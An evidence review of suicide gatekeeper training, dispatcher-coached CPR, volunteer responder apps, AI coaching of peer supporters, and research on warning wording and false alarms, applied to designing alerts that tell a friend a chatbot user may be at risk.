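The best evidence that training might save lives comes from comparisons large enough to count deaths. The US federal Garrett Lee Smith programme funds youth suicide prevention in states and tribal communities, and gatekeeper training is its most common activity. *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* (Walrath, Garraza and colleagues, 2015) compared counties that held training sessions with similar counties that did not. In the year after the sessions, the counties with training had 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24.

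The government had not assigned counties at random, so those that ran the programme may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Walrath and colleagues therefore looked at deaths that the programme should not have affected, and found no significant difference in adult suicides or in young people's deaths from other causes. These results make a general difference between the counties, such as better health care, a less likely explanation. They do not rule out something that affected only young people's suicides, such as a local effort that began at the same time.

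Suicide attempts followed a similar pattern. *Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* (2015) uses a national survey to compare 466 counties that ran the programme with 1,161 that did not. In the following year, the programme counties had 4.9 fewer attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23 (confidence interval 1.8 to 8.0). The study found no sign of a difference after that year.

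The effect on deaths lasted a little longer. In *Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (2019), Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues estimated 0.9 fewer youth suicides per 100,000 after one year and 1.1 fewer after two years (2.4 fewer in rural counties). They found no significant reduction three or more years after a county's activities had stopped. A fading benefit is plausible, since trainees forget skills and change jobs.

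Continuing the programme may produce a larger total benefit. ACAMH's *Long-term youth suicide prevention programs can have sustained effects*, a summary of the 2019 study, reports 3.32 fewer deaths per 100,000 young people in total over four years in counties with one year of activity, and 13.3 fewer over seven years in counties with four years of activity. The second figure and both ends of its interval are almost exactly four times those of the first. This suggests that the researchers' model treated each year of activity as adding the same benefit, so the larger figure is probably not independent evidence that continuing the programme increases the benefit.

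As in Gujarat, gatekeeper training was one part of a larger programme. Communities also ran screening, public education and crisis hotlines, and built links with local services. Christine Walrath, who led the 2015 study of deaths, explained in *Youth Suicide Can Be Decreased With Comprehensive Prevention Program* (2015) that because suicide is rare, the researchers needed many counties and could not tell which parts worked best. SPRC's *The impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*, a summary by a US suicide prevention centre, reports that Walrath and colleagues recommended training as one part of a broader local plan. They also speculated that gatekeepers might matter most where professional help is scarce or people are reluctant to use it, which would fit the larger effect in rural counties.

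### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Researchers have more direct evidence on whether asking about suicide plants the idea than on whether training helps. Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, surveyed 2,342 students at six New York State high schools. They randomly chose which classes would get a version of the survey with questions about suicide. Two days later, they asked all the students about suicide.

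Students who had already been asked were no more distressed than the others, and 4.7% of them reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked reported fewer suicidal thoughts than those who had not. Depressed students who had been asked were also less distressed than depressed students who had not.

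A rough calculation from these percentages gives an interval from 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to 2.4 points more, so the trial alone cannot exclude a small harm. But DeCou and Schumann, in *On the iatrogenic risk of assessing suicidality*, combined 13 studies and also found no significant harm from asking about suicide. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomised trial among patients in London with signs of depression, found that screening did not appear to make them feel that life was not worth living.

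Hennefield, Luking and colleagues (2026) extend this work to younger children in *Asking Preadolescents About Suicide Is Not Associated With Increased Suicidal Thoughts*. They followed 192 children with an average age of 10 for a year, questioning those with a history of suicidal thoughts every week and the others every month. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that children who answered more surveys were not significantly more likely to report suicidal thoughts, and that being asked once did not predict such thoughts the next time. The study is weaker than the New York trial because it had no group of children who were never asked, and Hennefield and colleagues do not claim that asking carries no risk.

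On this evidence, a recipient who is unsure whether to ask should ask. However, the studies mostly used questionnaires or trained staff, and a frightened parent may ask in a very different way. The same National Elf Service article cites research in which young people described formal risk assessments as inflexible and likely to invalidate their feelings. A parent working through a list of questions from a help page could come across the same way.

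Much less is known about harm from what a helper does after asking. Cochrane found no published data on adverse effects of mental health first aid, and Jorm and colleagues did not formally ask about adverse effects because they regarded the course as education. Wellbery's short note in *Tips from Other Journals* (2005) mentions studies in which some school suicide prevention programmes had no benefit and may have caused harm, but those were educational programmes for students, not conversations with a worried adult.

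In the trial with parents, 36% of teenagers whose parents had taken the mental health course reported high distress at some point in the first year, compared with 17% of those whose parents had learned physical first aid. The groups had been close at the start (27% and 23%) and were almost identical after two years (32% and 33%). Morgan and colleagues tested many outcomes, so this one bad result may well be chance, and they reported no harms from the trial. But a parent who has just learned to look for signs of trouble might watch a teenager too closely or question them too often, and an alert could easily lead a parent to do the same.

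## Trials of summoning and coaching untrained helpers

Gatekeeper courses prepare people for a conversation that may come months later, or never. Emergency services often use live coaching instead, guiding an untrained caller step by step while the caller is helping. Researchers have studied live coaching most closely in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. In CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation), a helper pushes repeatedly on the patient's chest to keep blood moving. According to the *CPR LifeLinks Implementation Toolkit*, a US government guide for emergency services, the chance of survival falls by about 7% to 10% for every minute without CPR. Professional rescuers can take 10 to 15 minutes to reach a patient even in a city, so a relative may be the only person who can help in time.

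### How a call-taker coaches a caller

The call-taker confirms the address and then asks whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If the answer to both questions is no, the call-taker starts coaching. A caller confused by "conscious" may understand "awake" better. People in cardiac arrest often gasp for the first few minutes, and callers mistake this for breathing, so the call-taker can ask a caller who isn't sure to hold the phone to the patient's mouth.

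The table paraphrases the instructions that follow.

| What the call-taker tells the caller to do | Why |
|---|---|
| Put the phone on speaker | The caller needs both hands and has to keep listening |
| Get the patient onto their back on the floor | Compressions work best on a hard surface |
| Kneel beside the patient | The caller can then push from above |
| Put the heel of one hand on the centre of the chest and the other hand on top | This puts the pressure in the right place |
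| Keep both arms straight and push hard and fast | Callers usually push too gently |
| Let the chest rise fully after each push | The heart refills as the chest rises |
| Count out loud | The call-taker can hear whether the rate is right (100 to 120 a minute) |
| Keep going until the ambulance crew takes over | Blood pressure drops to zero within seconds of a pause |

The call-taker gives one instruction at a time and stays on the line to count, encourage and correct. If the patient is too heavy to move, the call-taker asks whether anyone else is there, since distressed callers may not think to fetch a relative from the next room.

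Call-takers learn to give orders politely but firmly. HMP Global Learning Network's *Telephone CPR* says they should never ask whether callers are willing to do CPR, because someone under that much pressure can too easily say no. They should say, "You need to do chest compressions. I will help you—let's start."

They also learn to begin when in doubt. In one study cited in the toolkit, chest compressions injured only 2% of patients who turned out not to be in cardiac arrest. The injuries were typically broken ribs, and no patient had internal organ damage.

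Live coaching requires training for the call-taker rather than the caller. The American Heart Association's *Public Safety Answering Point Recommendations* call for three to four hours of initial training and two to three hours a year after that. The association's target is for the caller to begin compressions within two minutes.

A script alone may not be enough. Call-takers in Deschutes County, Oregon, had one, but nobody knew how consistently or quickly they used it. Staff began reviewing recordings of calls and giving the call-takers feedback, while the fire department in Bend, the county's largest city, improved its own CPR. Between 2012 and 2018, survival in Bend among the patients with the best prospects rose from 20% to 70%. The toolkit credits both changes, so it is unknown how much of the rise was due to coaching.

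### Coached callers and trained bystanders

*Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, reports that large randomised trials of coaching against no coaching are lacking, so the evidence that coaching saves lives comes mostly from comparing periods or places. One of the larger comparisons covered 6,494 cardiac arrests in Ontario before and after call-takers began coaching. *Multi-centre implementation of an Educational program*, by the same research group, reports that the share of patients given CPR by a bystander rose from 14.9% to 28.7%, and survival from 4.1% to 5.2%.

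About 14 more patients in every 100 got CPR, and about one more survived. Call-takers recognised only two-thirds of the cardiac arrests, so coaching could not help the other third. Gasping accounted for nearly half of the arrests they missed.

It is less clear whether coached beginners do as well as trained bystanders. According to the toolkit, coached callers with little or no training are as effective as trained ones. But in *CPR initiated after telephone-assisted instruction produces a better outcome*, Inaba, Kamikura and colleagues (2012) found that coached CPR was better than none, though less effective than CPR that Japanese bystanders began on their own initiative. Bystanders who start unprompted probably start sooner and may have more skill and confidence, so the comparison doesn't show how the coached callers would have done if they had taken a course.

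Teaching the public in advance does not always raise survival either. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*, reported no improvement in survival from a North Carolina programme that combined community education with changes to emergency services.

### Three trials of simpler instructions

The script above leaves out rescue breaths, in which the helper blows air into the patient's mouth. Call-takers once routinely taught both breaths and compressions, which could take 2.4 minutes. Three randomised trials tested whether teaching compressions alone would save more lives.

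The first trial took place in Seattle. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation* (Hallstrom and colleagues, 2000) found that call-takers delivered the complete instructions in 81% of cases when they taught only compressions, compared with 62% when they also taught mouth-to-mouth. The compression-only instructions also took 1.4 minutes less. *CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing* (Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger trial in London and two counties in Washington State, where call-takers opened a sealed envelope to find out which instructions to give. *Compression-Only CPR or Standard CPR in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Svensson, Bohm and colleagues, 2010) reports the same kind of trial across Sweden.

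| Trial | Patients analysed | Survival, compressions only | Survival, compressions and breaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom and colleagues | 520 | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rea and colleagues | 1,941 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Svensson and colleagues | 1,276 | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The Swedish figures are for survival to 30 days, and the others are for survival until the patient left hospital. More patients survived with the simpler instructions in every trial, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *Telephone-assisted CPR* summarises a meta-analysis of the three trials that did find a significant difference. Survival was 14% with the simpler instructions and 12% with the others, or about one extra survivor for every 41 patients.

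The separate trials missed this difference, but they were too small to detect it reliably. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, that would take about 4,400 patients per group, and the largest trial had fewer than 1,000 per group. The Swedish researchers had planned for 2,213 per group. They randomised 3,809 cases but could analyse only 1,276 (Washington University in St. Louis, *Critical Review Form*, 2018). They also excluded callers who already knew CPR, so their result applies mainly to beginners, as most alert recipients would be.

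Rea and colleagues listened to recordings of the calls. About 10% of callers given the fuller instructions never got past the breaths. Half of them heard how to give breaths but gave none, and the other half gave breaths but no compressions. Patients received compressions in 72.7% of calls with the fuller instructions, compared with 80.5% of calls with the simpler ones. Helpers can therefore get stuck on the first task and never reach a later one that matters more.

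However, the extra survival may have come from the compressions themselves rather than from easier instructions, because leaving out breaths keeps blood moving with fewer interruptions. If simplicity had helped only by getting more callers to start, the advantage should have disappeared among patients whose callers did start, but Rea and colleagues found that it was usually larger among them. This comparison is not fully randomized, because callers who gave compressions under one set of instructions may differ from those who did so under the other. Still, it suggests that at least part of the benefit was physical and has no equivalent in a conversation.

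Simpler instructions may also be worse for some patients. Among people whose cardiac arrest did not begin with a heart problem, and who may have needed oxygen more urgently, 5.0% survived with the simpler instructions and 7.2% with the fuller ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but any script that gives the best advice for most people may be worse for a minority.

The London and Washington trial also indicates roughly how many false alarms emergency services will accept. Call-takers opened an envelope only after judging that the patient was probably in cardiac arrest, yet about 37% of these patients were not. That error rate seems reasonable, since compressions rarely injure anyone and waiting can be fatal.

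Later research also supports simplicity. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review, links scripts with fewer questions to faster recognition and earlier compressions. The evidence for leaving out breaths is mixed. Some studies in the review found better outcomes when callers gave both breaths and compressions, though in one study this was feasible in only 10% of cases. In Sweden, Riva, Boberg and colleagues are testing whether people who have already had CPR training can also skip the breaths without lowering survival (*Compression-Only or Standard Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Trained Laypersons*, 2024).

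### Apps that summon volunteers

A caller may be too frail or too upset to do CPR, so several countries have systems that find volunteers near a suspected cardiac arrest and alert them by phone. The first randomised trial of such a system ran in Stockholm from April 2012 to December 2013, with 9,828 volunteers trained in CPR. According to Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial, cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015), the system located volunteers within 500 metres of 667 cardiac arrests and alerted them for a randomly chosen 46% of those arrests.

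In a trial led by Ringh, bystanders did CPR in 62% of cases with an alert and 48% of those without one. He and his colleagues concluded that alerting volunteers significantly increased bystander CPR. The trial was too small to settle whether the alerts also increased survival.

The next question was whether volunteers should also fetch a defibrillator, a device that can restart the heart with an electric shock. A trial in Sweden and Denmark, described on the clinical trials website Syfrah, was designed to send some volunteers to collect the nearest defibrillator and others directly to the patient. The trial did not get past its first phase. In *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests*, Delardes, Gregers and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the pandemic and to volunteers not following the plan, which meant that many cases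 got the treatment meant for the other group. Patients may benefit when volunteers decide for themselves what to do, but this makes it hard to compare different instructions.

The best evidence on survival is the HeartRunner trial in and around Copenhagen, which the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in August. The trial randomly assigned 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests to either an ambulance alone or an ambulance plus an alert to volunteers, who did not need any training. When volunteers were an estimated three to nine minutes away, alerting them raised the share of patients who got CPR from a bystander from 75% to 86%, and the share who got a shock from a bystander from 6% to 14%. But alerts did not significantly change 30-day survival, which was 13% with an alert and 14% without one in this group, and 15% and 17% when volunteers were less than three minutes away.

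The alerts therefore brought people who helped, but they did not detectably improve survival. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, pointed out that ambulances in the area arrived in about seven minutes, which left volunteers little time to make a difference. Three-quarters of the patients would have had CPR from a bystander even without an alert.

Suppose, for example, that 16% of patients survive with CPR from a bystander and 8% survive without it (these figures are invented). Raising the share who get CPR from 75% to 86% would then raise overall survival only from 14.0% to 14.9%, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients per group to detect the difference. HeartRunner's result makes a large benefit unlikely where ambulances are fast, but it cannot rule out a small one.

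Delardes and colleagues found a more favourable result in the Australian state of Victoria. Patients had 37% higher odds of surviving to leave hospital when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance than when no volunteer came (confidence interval 2% to 85%). The researchers adjusted for differences such as the patient's age and how long the ambulance took, but not for other illnesses or the skill of the crew. Volunteers who arrived after the ambulance made no detectable difference, which is consistent with early help improving survival, but the study was not randomised.

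Results were less encouraging in a Danish registry study of 29,445 cardiac arrests. Patients did no better when volunteers began resuscitation than when ambulance crews did, while people already at the scene played a decisive role, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Hurtig indsats fra personer på stedet spiller afgørende rolle ved hjertestop*.

### How often volunteers arrive, and how it affects them

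In Victoria, volunteers attended 1,158 of 9,196 cardiac arrests (12.6%), but in about half of those cases the ambulance was already there. Volunteers therefore arrived before the ambulance for only 6% of all patients. This share grew from 0.8% in 2018 to 12.8% in 2023, as the scheme opened to more people and alerted them over a wider area. In the Capital Region of Denmark, volunteers reached the patient first in 40% of cases during the first year of its scheme, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Citizen responders do more than running to save people's lives*.

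The Danish app alerts a fixed number of volunteers at once, whether or not they accept. The app in Victoria alerts the three nearest people, then keeps alerting others until three have accepted. Delardes and colleagues suggest that the Danish method is probably faster, while the Australian method makes it more certain that enough people are coming.

Call-takers in the Danish capital region had to press a button to alert volunteers, and they did so in only 57% of eligible cases (Sciencenews.dk, *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*). Some decisions not to press it were probably right, since the call-taker may know of a danger at the scene that does not appear in the data. But the researchers also saw room for improvement (Shahriari, Kjærulf and colleagues, 2025, *Underutilized Potential of a Nationwide Community First Responder System*), and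 the button is now easier to reach.

Even active volunteers rarely have to act. Denmark had 61,540 active volunteers in August (B.T., *Ny rekord*, 2026), and about 85 people a day respond to an alert (B.T., *Hjerteløbere er fremme på rekordtid men læge ser plads til forbedringer*, 2026), or about one response per volunteer every two years. People who act so rarely have little chance to keep up a skill, which is a good reason to give them instructions at the moment they need them.

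Delardes and colleagues cite several studies that found a very low risk of psychological harm to volunteers. They still recommend offering volunteers a debriefing and psychological support, partly because volunteers in Victoria attended 41 cases of the kinds the scheme tries to exclude, such as injuries. Volunteers can be sent to such cases because distressed callers cannot always tell the ambulance service what has happened.

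Patients' relatives found a volunteer's presence comforting, but volunteers without health care training felt unprepared to support the relatives emotionally. They had come to do a physical task and felt least ready for talking to someone in distress, which is most of what a trusted contact has to do.

### What would carry over to a suicidal friend

Much of what the recipient of an alert has to do is practical, beyond the conversation itself. They have to call the person, try another way if there is no answer, decide whether to involve someone else, and perhaps phone a crisis line with the person and arrange when to talk again. A coach could give these tasks one at a time. The alert might begin with "Call Maya now", and only a recipient who reported no answer would see advice on whom to try next. This would suit a frightened recipient better than a long guide that covers every possibility.

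A conversation with a friend at risk is harder to script than chest compressions, which are the same for nearly everyone and which an unconscious patient cannot object to. The friend can deny everything, hang up or, like some of the young people the Dutch gatekeepers approached, refuse help. A fixed script cannot cover every refusal, and this is when the recipient of an alert would most want to ask an experienced person for advice.

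The rule of starting CPR when in doubt applies only partly to helping someone at risk of suicide. The rule makes sense for CPR because poor compressions are nearly always better than none. Research on asking about suicide has not detected harm from the question, so a coach could reasonably encourage a hesitant recipient to ask it. But nobody has shown that a poor conversation is better than none, and sending the police to someone who was never in danger could do serious harm. A coach should be much more cautious about sending the police than a call-taker is about starting compressions.

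We also don't know which part of the conversation matters most. Researchers could simplify CPR because animal experiments had suggested that compressions provided most of the benefit. Cutting the advice for worried friends to one or two items would make it easier to follow, but might remove the one that helps.

Call-takers can hear the caller counting, so they can correct mistakes. Seeing the caller may help more. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* combined two clinical studies in which 22.3% of patients survived with video coaching and 10.7% with voice coaching. Callers who can manage a video call may differ from other callers, so the difference probably overstates the benefit. In simulations, though, helpers gave about 108 chest compressions a minute with video, within the recommended range, and only 91 with voice alone.

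A coach who listened to a conversation about suicide could also give better advice, but the person at risk would have to know and agree, and many would feel ambushed by a stranger on the line. Coaching the recipient by text before and after the conversation would be less intrusive. A recipient who has hours instead of minutes can rehearse the first sentence, which no call-taker could allow time for. But a recipient who waits until the weekend to talk to the person will need coaching again then.

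A crisis-line counsellor could take the call-taker's role by helping a friend plan the conversation and staying available during it. The main difference is that a person who phones about a cardiac arrest is already talking to the coach, whereas the recipient of an alert has to decide to seek one out. A button in the alert that connected the recipient directly to a counsellor would remove that step.

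### AI as the coach

AI could coach many more recipients than crisis lines can. None of the alerts that OpenAI and Meta describe offers live coaching from a person or software. Recipients can ask a chatbot for advice, but they have to think of it themselves.

The best-known experiment on AI coaching for untrained supporters dates from 2023, before today's much more capable models. Ashish Sharma, Tim Althoff and colleagues worked with 300 members of TalkLife, an online peer-support network. All wrote replies to posts from people in distress. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI system called HAILEY to suggest phrases to add or replace. With this help, replies scored 19.6% higher for empathy. Among supporters who said they found it hard to give support, the gain was 38.9%.

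This suggests that an AI coach could most help the alert recipients who are least sure what to write. But the experiment excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, and it could not show whether the replies made anyone feel better, because the people who wrote the posts never received them. Participants also answered single posts from strangers, whereas a trusted contact has to keep a conversation going with someone who knows how they normally write and might be hurt to discover that software had supplied the words.

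An AI coach would therefore be safer helping the recipient plan the conversation than dictating it. It could ask whether they have called yet, suggest one direct question in their own style, and bring in a counsellor if the answer is alarming. It would also need something like the call-taker's two-minute target, because a nervous friend could spend an hour perfecting the first message instead of sending it.

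## Experiments on how warnings are worded and how often they are sent

A coach can help only if the recipient opens the alert and takes it seriously. No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of an alert about a friend's suicide risk. But researchers have studied warnings about wildfires, earthquakes and unsafe websites, and sometimes recorded what people did as well as what they thought of the message.

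### What a complete warning contains

Specialists broadly agree on what a public warning should contain. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* lists five elements: who is sending the warning, what the danger is and what it could do, where it is, what to do about it, and when it starts and ends. In an alert about a friend, the person's name matters more than the place, and the most useful detail about timing is how soon to act.

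People rarely act as soon as they get a warning. They first work out what it means, whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, and they look for confirmation. Researchers call this milling. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), milling happens regardless of the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. A warning that leaves out information can prolong milling, because people go looking for what is missing.

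Someone who gets an alert about a friend might first try to confirm it by rereading the friend's recent messages, searching the web to see whether the text is a scam, or asking a mutual acquaintance, who would then also learn of the alert. The best way to confirm the alert is to call the friend, which is also what the alert is meant to prompt. A well-written alert could therefore present the call as the way to find out what is going on.

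*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of phone alert for five hazards, including blackouts, heavy snow and chemical releases. Participants read either an incomplete alert in the usual American style, a complete alert in that style, or a complete alert that followed the Warning Lexicon, a standard format with set contents. The 973 participants were from New York City, according to slides by Sutton (2025). Those who read the standardised alert understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it than the others did, so the way an alert presented information mattered as well as its completeness. But the study measured what people thought, and the gatekeeper studies showed that greater confidence can do little to change behaviour.

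In a later experiment, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026, *Content Mapping*) removed the elements one at a time from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect of each omission depended on the hazard, so the element whose omission matters most in a wildfire warning may not be the one that matters most in an alert about a friend.

The magazine Government Technology reported that, in experiments by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, alerts worked best when they began with a recognisable source, then gave the guidance, and then described the hazard. American standards at the time put the hazard and location first. Beginning with the source makes particular sense when the recipient may suspect a scam. Longer messages also did better than very short ones in the experiments.

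### What people did when their phones warned of an earthquake

People who receive an earthquake alert on their phone have to act at once. In April 2025, Google's Android system alerted more than 16 million people to a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Marmara Ereğlisi in Türkiye. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that recipients were very likely to protect themselves or warn others. People who got the alert in good time found it more useful and expected to trust the system more in future. These results come from user feedback, and people who had acted may have been more likely to respond.

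Kazuya Nakayachi, a psychologist at Doshisha University in Japan, said in Crisis Response Journal's *Earthquake early warning* that designers expect people to take protective action immediately, but that people rarely do and instead stay still and look at their phones. *ShakeAlert earthquake warnings can give people time to protect themselves*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, also reported that few recipients of the American system's warnings had taken protective action.

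Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason. After earthquakes in Venezuela, PhoneArena's *Venezuela's quakes proved Android's earthquake alerts matter* reported that many people had never seen such an alert and were unsure what it meant, so they often did not respond. In New Zealand, about a quarter to a third of people knew that Google had sent their alert, and most thought it came from an official agency (Rotorua Now's *Do you know how to react to earthquake warnings?*).

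Most trusted contacts who receive an alert will never have seen one before, and perhaps a year will have passed since they agreed to the role. A company could send a practice alert, clearly labelled as a test, as soon as the contact accepts. This would show the contact what a real alert looks like and let the company check that the phone number works.

### Browser warnings: repetition and design

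Web browsers warn users about dangerous sites but often let them continue. Browsers can record these choices, so researchers can study millions of real decisions. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
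| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the warnings about malicious and fake sites, which were almost never false alarms. Warnings about insecure connections were often false, usually because someone had set up the site badly. Chrome users may also have seen these warnings more often, because Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit.

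Repeated exposure can make people pay less attention to a warning, which psychologists call habituation. Chrome's figures fit this. The most common connection error made up 56% of these warnings, and users ignored it 81.8% of the time. Expired security certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings, and users ignored those 57.4% of the time. The errors differ in other ways, so frequency may not fully explain the gap. Akhawe and Felt still advised designers to limit how many warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

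Google then tried to improve Chrome's connection warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced a technical paragraph with one plain sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". They showed four versions of the warning to randomly chosen users of Chrome's test releases.

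| Wording | Design | Warnings after which users stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The effect of the new wording alone was so small that it could easily be chance. The new design added 26 percentage points to the share of warnings that people heeded. When Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% some months later, so the improvement was not just due to novelty.

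Users did not need to understand the warning to follow it. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked people to choose between two possible consequences of ignoring the warning. With the new wording, 49.2% chose correctly, no better than guessing. The researchers had tried to make the warning simple, brief and specific, as standard advice recommends, but found that they could not fully achieve all three at once.

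A prominent "Call Maya" button might therefore matter more than careful wording. But a browser user can stay safe by closing a page, while the recipient of an alert has to begin a difficult conversation, so they also need to understand why they are calling. Felt and colleagues also cite research in which people were more likely to follow the instruction "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room", so "call her" is probably better than "reach out" or "check in".

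### Plans made before the alert arrives

Another way to get people to act is to have them decide in advance what they will do. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a particular moment to an action, as in "If I get an alert about Maya, I will call her at once." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the situation then prompts the action, so the person does not have to decide what to do. They cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found a standardised effect of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals.

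Later estimates are lower. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found an average effect of 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*. One correction for unpublished results reduced the overall effect to 0.15. If half of recipients would call promptly without a plan, an effect of 0.27 would raise that share to about 61%, and an effect of 0.15 would raise it to about 56%.

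This would be a useful gain for something that takes a minute. Plans worked better when people used the if-then form, cared about the goal and rehearsed the plan, and all three seem feasible for a friend who has just agreed to be a contact. The invitation could ask the friend to complete two sentences, "If an alert comes, I will..." and "If nobody answers, I will..." It is unclear whether the plan would still work a year later, so the alert could quote it.

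### The arithmetic of false alarms

Good wording is of little use if most alerts are wrong, which can easily happen because few users are at risk. A hypothetical chatbot has a million users in a given week, of whom 0.15% are at risk. Its software flags 80% of the at-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Staff then approve 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the wrong ones. All these rates except the 0.15% are invented.

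| | People at risk | People not at risk | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the software | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11% |
| Approved by staff | 1,080 | about 499 | 68% |

If *b* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of those users whom the software flags, and *f* the share of other users whom it flags by mistake, the precision before review is

*bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

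Because *b* is so small, precision depends heavily on *f*. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of people instead of 1%, precision would be 55% before review and 96% after it. Precision depends just as much on review. If the software still wrongly flagged 1% of people but staff dismissed 80% of the wrong flags instead of 95%, precision after review would be only 35%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This doesn't measure how many people are in danger, because some of those users may be in no immediate danger and others who are in danger may never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate could change considerably.

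At these rates, a user who is never at risk would have a 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm in any week (1% × 5%). If the errors were independent, about one contact in 40 (2.6%) would get a false alarm over a year, and hardly any would get several. In reality the errors would cluster. Someone who uses a chatbot to write bleak fiction could trigger repeated alerts, all sent to the same friend.

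### When people stop responding

The cry-wolf effect is the idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The clearest evidence for it comes from a laboratory study, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). In the study, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm signalled faulty containers. The students did another task at the same time and knew how often the alarm was right.

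When only 10% of alarms were correct, the students eventually responded to about 16% of them. When 70% or 90% were correct, they responded to almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Ignoring them was sensible under the experiment's rules, because students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

The sensible choice changes when the stakes are unequal. If responding to a true alarm brings a benefit *B* and responding to a false one does harm *C*, responding is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). With equal stakes, as in the experiment, that threshold is 50%. If reaching someone at risk does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary call does harm, the threshold falls to about 2%, so a friend should call even if the alert has only an 11% chance of being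 right. The threshold for sending the police would be much higher, because a mistaken police visit does more harm.

In further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against other data before responding. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, though giving participants an additional task affected the result. A friend can check an alert by calling, but may be more tempted to dismiss it while at work.

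False alarms had a much smaller effect in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), a paid online experiment with 2,000 British adults. Participants saw ten forecasts of extreme weather and said how much they would pay for protection each time. In one group, about 42% of the earlier warnings had proved correct, compared with about 75% in the group with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the final round, the first group offered 305 points on average, about 8% less than the second group's 330 (a standardised effect of −0.20).

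The forecasts in that experiment included probabilities, which may have helped. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trust and follow weather warnings more when the warnings include a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). A person told there is a 60% chance of a storm is less likely to feel misled if the storm doesn't come.

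Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents of the Southeast protected themselves. Residents who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Death counts are more reliable than people's own accounts of what they did, but places with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as housing or the time of day when tornadoes strike.

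People seem to forgive a false alarm more easily when they can see why it happened. In the Android earthquake system's first three years, 85% of people who gave feedback on an alert had felt shaking, according to *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Quartz's *World's biggest earthquake alert network runs on Android* reports that even those who had felt nothing were glad of the alert and expected to trust the system more next time. Their alerts were near misses, since an earthquake had usually occurred. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises agencies to limit scepticism by being open about their mistakes.

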